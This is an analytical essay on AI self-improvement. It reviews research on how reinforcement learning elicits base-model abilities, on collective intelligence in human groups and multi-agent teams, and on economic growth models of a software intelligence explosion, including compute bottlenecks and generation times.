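In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what RL adds to a base model by reproducing its effects with steering vectors. The base model writes the solution while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where the two would choose different next tokens, a program uses the reasoning model's activations to pick one of 5 to 15 steering vectors and applies it to the base model. Each vector corresponds to a type of reasoning step, such as checking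 a result. For models trained by RL, these hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, although the program steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. Random vectors made the base model worse.

This suggests that RL mostly taught the models when to take steps they could already take. But the evidence is weaker for larger models and harder problems, where the hybrids recovered only 49 to 60% of the gap. The reasoning model also has to keep running to determine when to steer, so the base model doesn't gain an ability it can use alone.

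Similar results exist outside language. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), steering vectors recovered 90 to 96% of the gain that RL produced in six image-generating models.

### Thirteen trained numbers

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) probably reports the smallest successful change so far. Morris and colleagues used RL to adjust only 13 numbers, which raised a Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Adjusting 120 numbers raised it to 95%, about as high as full training. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, the size of 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to hold much mathematics, so the model must have acquired nearly all the skill it needed in earlier training.

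The headline figure probably overstates the gain in reasoning. The same Qwen model scored 88% on GSM8K before any of this training in the paper's second set of tests, so part of the rise from 76% may come from how the model presented its answers. The average over six mathematics benchmarks, several of them much harder, is more convincing. It rose from 40.3% to 53.2% with 196 trained numbers and to 55.2% with full training, so training 196 numbers produced 87% of the gain from full training. For a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, though, it produced only about 29%.

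Each of the 13 numbers sets the strength of a fixed pattern of changes across many of the model's weight matrices, rather than the value of a single weight. The adjustment therefore contains little information but affects much of the network, which makes it more like heating a vessel of gas than pushing one molecule. For this reason, the result doesn't prove that a model has a small control for intelligence. Once the score reaches what full training would give, adjusting the numbers further also doesn't improve it.

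Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best scores, and Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Imitation worked less well than RL at this scale, reaching only 83% when they trained 13 numbers by having the model copy worked solutions. They argue that a worked solution contains a lot of irrelevant detail, while a reward indicates only whether the model succeeded, so the model has much less information to absorb.

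### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

The small updates seem to bring out ability that a model already has. Whether all RL does this is a long-running dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested it by giving each model many attempts at every problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model's chance of success on a problem is *p*, its chance of at least one success is

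1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 5% of the time and B 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves A 60% of the time but never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 3.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost always solves A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, while the RL-trained model still solves only A. RL has made the model much more useful but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

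Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. To check whether correct answers were just guesses, the researchers read one base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current RL can achieve. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found the same pattern in two smaller models.

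Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, did extend the range of problems that models could solve. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering vectors recovered only 11% of the gap for distilled models, perhaps because those models had learned kinds of steps that their base models lacked. But *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the same training method can bring out existing ability or create new ability, depending on the quality of the examples and on how far training lets the model move from where it started.

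### The replies to Yue and colleagues

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that pass@256 is an unfair test of ordinary RL. In training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the chance of success is probably around 1/8, and 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ is already almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so reduce its chances on other problems. They therefore concentrated training on problems that the model had rarely or never solved:

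| | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary RL | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| RL by Chen and colleagues | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

Ordinary RL shows the pattern that Yue and colleagues described, but the modified method avoids it. The gain on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, is only three of its 30 problems. Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RL, but a larger number became unsolvable. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The modified training is better evidence because it shows what happens when RL works on something different.

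Ordinary RL has trouble with the hardest problems because many versions of it compare each attempt with the group's average score. If every attempt at a problem fails, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first trained models on a few solutions from a stronger model, using problems at or just beyond the limit of the models being trained. RL could then build on the occasional success. Across five models, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The method is practical for most developers, but a laboratory with the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to learn from.

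RL sometimes extends what a model can do without such help. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that handles images and text could almost never solve mazes of more than two steps. On the harder mazes, it failed in all 512 attempts. After RL, it could solve mazes of about six steps, though it still succeeded only around 10% of the time on mazes with two turns.

A result like this may not require the model to learn any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes models more reliable at small steps, which lets them complete long solutions, as in the earlier example of the ten-step task. In practice the model has gained an ability, although it has only become more reliable at things it could already do.

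Models can also learn to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions such as *f* and *g*, then learned through RL to calculate *f*(*g*(*x*)), which their earlier training had not included. Qu's own experiments on three small models showed that models able to do every part reliably still failed to improve if they never happened to produce a complete solution. A modest number of examples of combined solutions was enough to get RL started.

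Qu therefore thinks the dispute has no single answer. If a base model sometimes solves a problem, RL makes success more frequent. If the model has the component skills but can't combine them, RL may teach it to combine them, provided it occasionally succeeds. If it lacks those skills, it needs other training first. This view fits most of the conflicting results and would explain why the same method can look powerful on one model and useless on another.

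*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that the pass@*k* test doesn't show which strategy a model used, or whether a seemingly new strategy was already in the pretraining data. Most of these experiments also used models with 32 billion weights or fewer and fairly little RL, so they are a poor guide to what much longer training would do for a much larger model.

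For self-improvement, it matters which of Qu's cases is typical. If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, it can produce one large gain but little after that. The base model's 96.2% on MATH-500 after 256 attempts would be roughly the highest score it could ever reach with a single attempt, even after RL. If RL teaches a model to combine abilities, one round of training could make new problems solvable in the next. *Composition-RL* (2026) provides some evidence for this, since training on pairs of linked problems raised a small model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. But in *OMEGA* (2025), RL strengthened individual mathematical skills and rarely produced new strategies, and scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed one. Even if training keeps extending what a model can do, progress doesn't accelerate unless each extension makes the next one easier.

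### How training assembles a skill

Training sometimes puts the parts of a skill together abruptly, as when the small models that Baherwani and colleagues studied learned to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The standard explanation of this skill is a circuit of two attention heads. Suppose the sequence contains an 8 followed by a 9. The first head records at each position the token before it, so the position of the 9 carries the information "preceded by 8". When the 8 appears again, the second head attends to that position and copies the 9.

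When the researchers transplanted attention patterns into an earlier copy of the model, it gained most of the skill. This was a local edit of an ability, but the patterns came from a later copy that had already learned the skill through training. Without the later copy, the researchers would have had to work out the circuit themselves. That is feasible for repeating a list of digits, but nobody knows what the corresponding circuit would be for choosing a good experiment.

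### What still takes training

Researchers can now edit at least a moderate number of individual facts in a model, change its style, and make it use its existing skills more often and at better moments. None of these experiments turned a weak base model into a strong one. The broad knowledge and component skills that the edits rely on have so far come from training on large amounts of data, which adjusts weights throughout the network.

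There is some truth to the claim that nobody can simply raise a model's intelligence by editing its internals. But a system that improves AI could instead train a successor from scratch, with better training code, data or practice problems. It could also rewrite the software around the model, as some experimental agents already do.

The difference between editing and training matters mainly because of the compute each requires. Adjusting 13 numbers takes far less than pretraining a new model, and most of the underlying ability comes from pretraining. Testing every idea with a full training run would quickly use up a laboratory's computing capacity, although small test runs can save much of that compute when their results carry over to large models.

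## Evidence from groups of people and of AI agents

A developer can also have many copies of a model work together without changing the model, as companies do with people. If the group can do things that no member could do alone, its ability is emergent in an obvious sense, and adding or reorganising members might increase it. How much this could speed up AI research depends on how much a group gains from each new member.

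### Giving groups an intelligence test

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave groups the equivalent of an IQ test. In their first study, 40 groups of three people spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements together and planning a shopping trip. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second study gave 152 groups of two to five people a wider range of tasks, and then an architectural design exercise.

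Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in the first study. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues named *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second, about as much as *g* does in individuals. A group's *c* score had a correlation of 0.52 with its result at checkers.

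Surprisingly, a group's *c* was only weakly correlated with its members' intelligence. Across both studies, the correlation was 0.15 with their average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the highest scorer, so these accounted for about 2% and 4% of the variation in *c*. It was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (a correlation of −0.41) and higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups with more women also had a higher *c*, largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test.

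If these results are right, *c* depends on how a group's members interact, and no member has it alone. Woolley and colleagues thought it would be much easier to raise than one person's intelligence, perhaps with better software for working together. But they only observed how people took turns, without trying to change it. Conversation may be more equal in some groups because everyone there has something useful to add, in which case making people take turns would do little to raise *c*.

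The first study was also too small to show that members' intelligence doesn't matter. It found a correlation of 0.19 between *c* and average intelligence, but with 40 groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47. Average IQ also varies less among random groups than IQ does among individuals, which makes any effect of IQ harder to detect. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average IQ of three random people has a standard deviation of only 8.7.

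### The dispute over collective intelligence

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, *c*. How a group worked together predicted *c* best, followed by the members' individual skill. However, critics later pointed out that all 22 studies were the team's own.

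Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every attempt by Woolley's collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. In one independent study of 86 online groups, only half the correlations between tasks were positive.

Rowe and colleagues also pooled results on how well *c* predicts performance on a separate task, and found an average correlation of 0.26 over eight samples. Members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 with performance, but only five samples had measured it. In three earlier meta-analyses, which covered a wider range of research on groups, the correlation between members' average IQ and group performance was 0.28. So *c* may predict a group's performance no better than its members' IQs do.

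Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that a general factor explains little of the variation on many group tasks. They suggested that some groups may not have tried very hard. Such groups would do badly at everything, which would make scores on different tasks look related even if the abilities behind them aren't. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) published a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

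Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, found a general factor, but attributed around 80% of the differences between groups to the IQs of their members. This is so far from the 2% in the original study that the choice of tasks probably matters. Bates and Gupta used several tasks known to be good measures of *g* in individuals, such as finding the missing letters in words.

More recent work has moved away from a single factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the scores better than one, though the sample is too small to settle the question. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the 22 studies and found that separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning explained the data better than the alternatives they tried.

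It is therefore unclear whether groups have a general intelligence of their own. A group can improve in either case, by recruiting more intelligent members if members' IQs explain most of the differences between groups, or by reorganising if the way members interact matters more.

### When a group beats its best member

The *c* factor describes differences between groups, so it doesn't show whether a group does better than its members would alone. *The Task Space*, a study of 1,231 people, tested this directly. Participants worked alone, in threes or in sixes on 20 different tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The researchers compared each group with the same number of people who had worked separately.

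Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93% of the conditions but beat the best individual in only 26%. Depending on the task, they did between three times worse and 60% better than the best person working alone.

A group doesn't need an emergent ability to beat its average member, because it can follow its best one. Adding members then brings diminishing returns, as choosing among more embryos does. If ability is normally distributed, the best of three random people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of six 1.27, and the best of twelve 1.63.

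Groups had the largest advantage on tasks where people could check whether an answer was right. In an anagram, once one person sees the word, the others can confirm it immediately. Groups also did relatively well on creative tasks and on tasks they could divide into parts, but worse when nobody could be sure that a solution would work. Even where groups did well, adding people did not bring increasing returns. When asked to think of ways to categorize foods, groups of three or six people produced only 1.6 times as many ideas as their best member would have produced alone.

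### Teams of AI agents with the same compute

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. A team of agents is hard to compare fairly with a single agent because the team usually uses more compute. Anthropic has reported that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

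Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and compute. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and operating a computer through typed commands. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

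- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system combines their results.
- Centralised: a lead agent hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- Decentralised: the agents exchange messages directly with each other.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs the work, but the others can also talk among themselves.

Teams did much better on some tasks and much worse on others:

| Task | Kind of team | Change from a single agent's score |
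|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | Least bad of the four | −39% |
| Planning in a game | Independent | −70% |

These are relative changes. If a single agent scored 30%, an 80.8% improvement would take the score to 54%, and a 70% loss would take it to 9%.

Financial analysis suits a team because different agents can look into different parts of a question. In the planning task, each step depends on the ones before it, so there is little to divide. A single agent remembers everything it has done, while team members have to summarise their work for each other and lose details. With a fixed amount of compute, the tokens they use for messages also leave fewer for the task. Teams did relatively badly on tasks that needed many tools, which Kim and colleagues attribute to each agent having too few tokens left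 to use the tools well.

Teams also spread mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured that independent teams of agents multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2, as early mistakes carried through to the final result. A lead agent that checked the work reduced this factor to 4.4.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose three copies each answer a question correctly 60% of the time and then vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time, despite using three times the computation. Voting often does help on short questions with no steps to carry out. Kim and colleagues cite results in which teams improved steadily as they grew, with five agents reaching 89% on a set of small programming problems. They argue that such results are misleading for longer work, where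 later steps build on a mistake before other agents can outvote it.

Adding agents tended to make results worse on tasks where a single agent already scored above 45%. Beyond that point there is less to gain, but the agents still have to coordinate. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in results on data it had not seen. The model was more reliable for comparing kinds of team, and correctly predicted the best one in 87% of new cases.

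A team's advantage on a given task may therefore disappear as models improve. But a laboratory trying to advance AI keeps taking on problems that no single agent can solve yet, and a team has the most room to help with those.

Groups of AI agents, like groups of people, did best on tasks that they could divide up and check. Some AI research fits this description. For example, a hundred agents can each try a different way of speeding up a piece of training code, and a timer shows which one worked. But extra agents have less to do when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

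None of this evidence measures returns to scale in the economists' sense, which would require doubling both the number of agents and the compute and checking whether the results more than doubled. Kim and colleagues held compute fixed, so they measured whether dividing it among several agents works better than giving it all to one. They mention earlier work in which performance rose with the number of agents and then levelled off, and other work that found no general pattern. Neither suggests increasing returns. A laboratory would also face limits on how much research it can usefully do in parallel.

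### Conversations inside a single model

Some of the benefits of a group may be available within one model. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) describe a study, which two of them worked on, that found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write something like a conversation between different points of view before they answer, with questions, objections, checks of claims and agreement. They call this a "society of thought".

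Conversational behaviour increases in a base model even when developers use reinforcement learning to reward only correct answers. Evans and colleagues say that this behaviour causes part of the models' advantage on hard problems, because prompting a model to produce more of it, or strengthening it in other ways, improved accuracy. They conclude that good reasoning is a social process even within one mind.

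The experiments support a weaker conclusion, that questioning its own work helps a model, which doesn't require more than one perspective. An improvement from prompting is also hard to interpret. Adding the word "To" to each question improved one of the models that Sinii and colleagues tested, though the word has no social content. To show that the different perspectives matter, researchers would need to compare these conversations with equally thorough checking in a single voice.

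This kind of reasoning avoids some of the difficulties of teamwork, because all the "speakers" share one memory and don't need to summarise anything for each other. For this reason, Kim and colleagues count a model that reflects on its own work as a single agent. But the speakers also have the same knowledge and may have the same blind spots.

### A social intelligence explosion

Evans and colleagues think the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, in which a single machine improves itself, is almost certainly wrong. They argue that intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relationships, and that it has always grown through new forms of social organisation. In their account, primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people pass on what they had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood.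 A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know what the system did for the economy, so they consider the system "functionally more intelligent than he was".

They expect the next explosion to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents, which would split into copies, share the work and combine the results. More powerful AI would then come from building better societies of agents and people rather than one enormous model.

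The evidence from agent teams supports only part of this. The right organisation can make a large difference, as the results on financial analysis show, but the wrong one can do more harm than good. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, more capable models raised average scores under every kind of organisation, so building a better model was the more dependable way to improve a team. Developers can improve both the model and the organisation, and a better model may also be better at organising other agents.

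Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" more loosely than Good did. They apply it to language and writing, and say that in a real sense the explosion is already here. Their usage covers changes that took thousands of years, so it doesn't require growth that speeds itself up. An explosion spread over many agents wouldn't necessarily be slow, since Good's argument applies equally well to a community of designers.

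The strongest part of their case is what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet. People build on what earlier generations discovered without rediscovering it, as Chollet also stressed. Human brains have changed little since the invention of writing, but people can now do a great deal that was impossible then. So a society's emergent capacity can grow enormously without any improvement in its individual members. This is good evidence against the claim that emergent intelligence can't be amplified.

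A cultural ratchet doesn't determine how fast such a capacity grows. Suppose a society knows 100 techniques, forgets 10% of them each generation and invents 20 new ones. Its knowledge grows more and more slowly and never exceeds 200 techniques, because at 200 it would forget as many as it invents. If it instead invents 20% of the number it already knows, its knowledge grows by a steady 10% a generation. As in the earlier example of the laboratory, the growth rate rises only if that 20% rises. A cultural ratchet is compatible with all three outcomes. The historical record is hard to interpret because the number of potential inventors also rose, which might have sped up progress even if existing knowledge didn't help people invent.

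AI agents differ from people in ways that could make them accumulate knowledge faster or slower. A person needs about twenty years to learn enough to contribute to research, and much of what they know is lost when they die. A copy of a trained model starts with everything the original learned, and none of that knowledge has to be lost. But a thousand copies also start with the same ideas, while a thousand people bring different training and experience. If new discoveries depend on seeing a problem differently, the copies may add much less than you would expect from their number.

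## The mathematics of increasing returns in self-improvement

Good argued that each machine could design a better one, but he didn't say how much better. In 2010, Chalmers assumed that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose this ability means the speed at which a system improves itself. A system that becomes 10% more capable then improves 10% faster, so its percentage growth rate stays the same. The laboratory described earlier follows this pattern, adding 10 units a month when its efficiency is 100 and 20 when it is 200. On this reading, proportionality produces steady exponential growth, which would eventually pass any level of intelligence. For the percentage rate to rise, a 10% gain has to make improvement more than 10% faster.

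### The standard model

Most recent models of self-improvement start from an equation for innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of software, measured by its algorithmic efficiency, and let *L* be the amount of research effort. Apart from a constant that sets the units, software improves at the rate

*dA/dt* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here λ measures the returns to adding effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because they duplicate some of each other's work. The models assume that λ is at most 1. The other constant, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If β is 1, the same effort always adds the same amount of efficiency, so the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles.

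Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *L*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, growth slows. Jones suggested that technology has kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, has grown too.

AI changes this because software can itself do research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in step with *A*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes this substitution, which gives, again leaving out a constant,

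growth rate = *A*^λ / *A*^β = *A*^(λ − β)

Better software now supplies more researchers but also leaves them with harder problems. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1.

Researchers can estimate *r* from past data. When software grows at a steady rate, *L*^λ and *A*^β must grow at the same rate, so software doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort.

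Feedback strength exceeds 1 exactly when *r* exceeds 1. Multiplying the last equation by *A* gives *dA/dt* = *A*^(1 + λ − β), so a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of improvement by (1 + λ − β)%, which is more than 1% exactly when λ is greater than β. Cunningham and colleagues get the same result by adding up feedback loops. Existing software affects further research directly, with a strength of 1 − β, and the AI researchers it runs contribute another λ. The two measures usually have different values. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and feedback strength is 1.1.

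In this model, the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests treating the model as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was a better use of its time.

### How fast the doublings come

When efficiency doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes one year:

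| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.57 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 years | 2.30 years | 30 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times form an infinite series that adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 years. According to the equation, efficiency becomes infinite at that point. At *r* = 0.7, software keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

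The row for an *r* of 1.2 overstates the pace because it assumes a β of 1. λ would then have to be 1.2, so doubling the researchers would more than double the speed of research. A more plausible combination with the same *r* is a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5. Each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last, a thousandfold gain takes 7.5 years, and all the doublings together take 15 years. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

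### Full and partial automation

Automating research would also give it a one-time speed-up, whatever the value of *r*. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much cognitive labour, but in a simple version of their model its research becomes only 15 times faster. The extra copies contribute a factor of 2.8, less than the 5.5 from faster thinking, because copies working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. After considering surveys of researchers and other estimates, they settle on a speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

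This eightfold speed-up matters more to their forecast than the acceleration that follows. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so the speed-up would shorten a doubling to about 11 days. With their median values for the other constants, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates. But since the first doubling takes only 11 days, an endless series of them would fit into about 11 months if nothing else intervened.

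Before full automation, people still do some of the research. If each 1% increase in AI labour raises total research effort by *s*% while the number of people stays fixed, λ in the growth equation is multiplied by *s*. Progress then accelerates by itself only if *r* × *s* is above 1. If *r* is 1.2, *s* has to be more than 0.83. A laboratory could therefore use AI in half of its research and still be well short of the threshold.

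But its progress may speed up in the meantime, because *s* rises as the laboratory automates more tasks. This could look just like self-sustaining acceleration for several years, but the acceleration stops when there is nothing left to automate, unless *r* is high enough to keep it going.

Cunningham and colleagues express the general version of this condition as a product of three numbers, which has to exceed 1:

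- the return to research, which is *r*;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

The choice of units for capability doesn't affect the product, because a change that doubles one of the last two numbers halves the other.

### When thinking can't replace compute

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Davidson and Houlden hold the supply of chips fixed and assume that cognitive labour and experimental compute contribute equally to research. Their median values for λ and β are 0.6 and 0.25, so *r* would be 2.4 if labour and compute grew together. If only labour grows, *r* halves to 1.2.

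Their calculation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution is 1. This number measures how easily one input can take the place of another. To see how much depends on it, suppose that labour and compute start at 1 unit each and carry equal weight, and that only labour increases. Under the formula economists usually use, total research effort is:

| Cognitive labour | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
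|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of thinking can more than double research effort. Extra labour also matters less as it becomes more abundant. In this example, *r* starts at 1.2 but falls to 1 once labour has increased by 40%, which ends the acceleration, and to about 0.2 after a tenfold increase. A high *r* today is therefore weak evidence of an explosion unless thinking can largely replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate whether it can, which they describe as inconclusive.

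If intelligence is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, the elasticity is more likely to be low, because even a very clever designer needs chips to test each change. Even then, thinking can replace some compute. Davidson and Houlden mention forecasts in which AI researchers save compute by running smaller experiments, choosing better ones and wasting less. The smooth scaling laws for language models also help, because researchers can often predict the result for a large model from a test on a small one that uses little compute.

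A fixed supply of compute can also limit the value of the discoveries themselves, because some methods are useful only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising efficiency further, even to a million, has no effect until the developer gets more training compute.

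There is evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs, though this may be because researchers expected to have more compute each year and looked for methods that would exploit it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

### The time each generation takes

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a laboratory has to find a better method, train a model with it, test the model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

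The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the simplest case in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to design computers twice as fast as the ones they run on. On the new computers they work twice as fast, so the second round takes one year. The third takes six months, and because each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years.

If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and doubling speed each time makes it at most 4,096 times greater. Larger gains per round would still give a finite result. For growth to become infinite in finite time, the times taken by the rounds must have a finite sum and the gains must have an infinite one. The gains can shrink from round to round and still have an infinite sum, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do.

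We can add such a minimum, of one month per generation, to the earlier example, where each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If each generation brings one doubling, the doubling time falls to a month after about seven years. Growth then settles at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. To people living through it, the difference between this and an infinite explosion might not matter much.

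Even if every generation takes the same time, growth can keep accelerating if each one brings a larger multiple than the one before, such as 2, then 4, then 16. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is more plausible that each generation improves by a roughly constant proportion. The paper describes a likely sequence in which progress starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as machines take over and generations get shorter, continues at a steady but much faster rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

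Shortening the loop also uses up some of the gains from better software. A developer who discovers how to train with half the compute can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, but can't do both in full. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their analysis in which some software progress goes into faster training runs, and say their overall conclusion still held.

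### Ceilings and temporary spurts

Algorithmic efficiency must have some limit, since no program will ever match a human expert while running on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden assume that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Suppose *r* starts at 1.2, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, and the limit is 30 doublings away, or about a billionfold. Each doubling then reduces *r* by 0.04. If the first doubling takes a year, the sixth and seventh are the fastest, at about 0.8 years each, and the twelfth takes longer than the first. The self-sustaining acceleration in this example is brief and fairly mild, so a thousandfold gain takes 8.6 years, compared with 10 at a steady pace.

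They guess at the actual limit by comparing AI with people. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations, and assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take about 10²⁸. Software could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient just by matching human learning. They then guess how much further it could improve, since human learning is itself imperfect: people learn from little data, much of it irrelevant to their work. Altogether, they estimate that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient.

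With this range and wide ranges for the other constants, they estimate a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. They stress that much of this is guesswork, especially the distance to the limit. The forecast also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and compute, so the probabilities would be much lower if the two are hard to substitute for each other.

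A spurt can also end because AI is better at improving some parts of the process than others. Cunningham and colleagues imagine training that needs two procedures, each using 50 units of compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency almost doubles, but improving that procedure further would bring hardly any gain. Some parts are also close to their own limits. Code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double in efficiency. AI may help most with parts where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with inventing new model designs.

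### Revenue that buys more chips

So far the supply of chips has been fixed, but better AI earns money, and a developer can spend it on chips. If that happens, compute is no longer an outside input, because AI's own success pays for it. Cunningham and colleagues work out the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with these economic loops included. It uses the following elasticities:

- *p* is the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency;
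- *c* is the response of the pace of research to AI capability;
- *y* is the response of revenue to AI capability;
- *t* is the response of AI capability to training compute and data;
- *e* is the response of the pace of research to the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers.

With β as before, and assuming that investment rises in proportion to revenue, algorithmic efficiency accelerates if

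*cp*/β + *yt* + *pye*/β > 1

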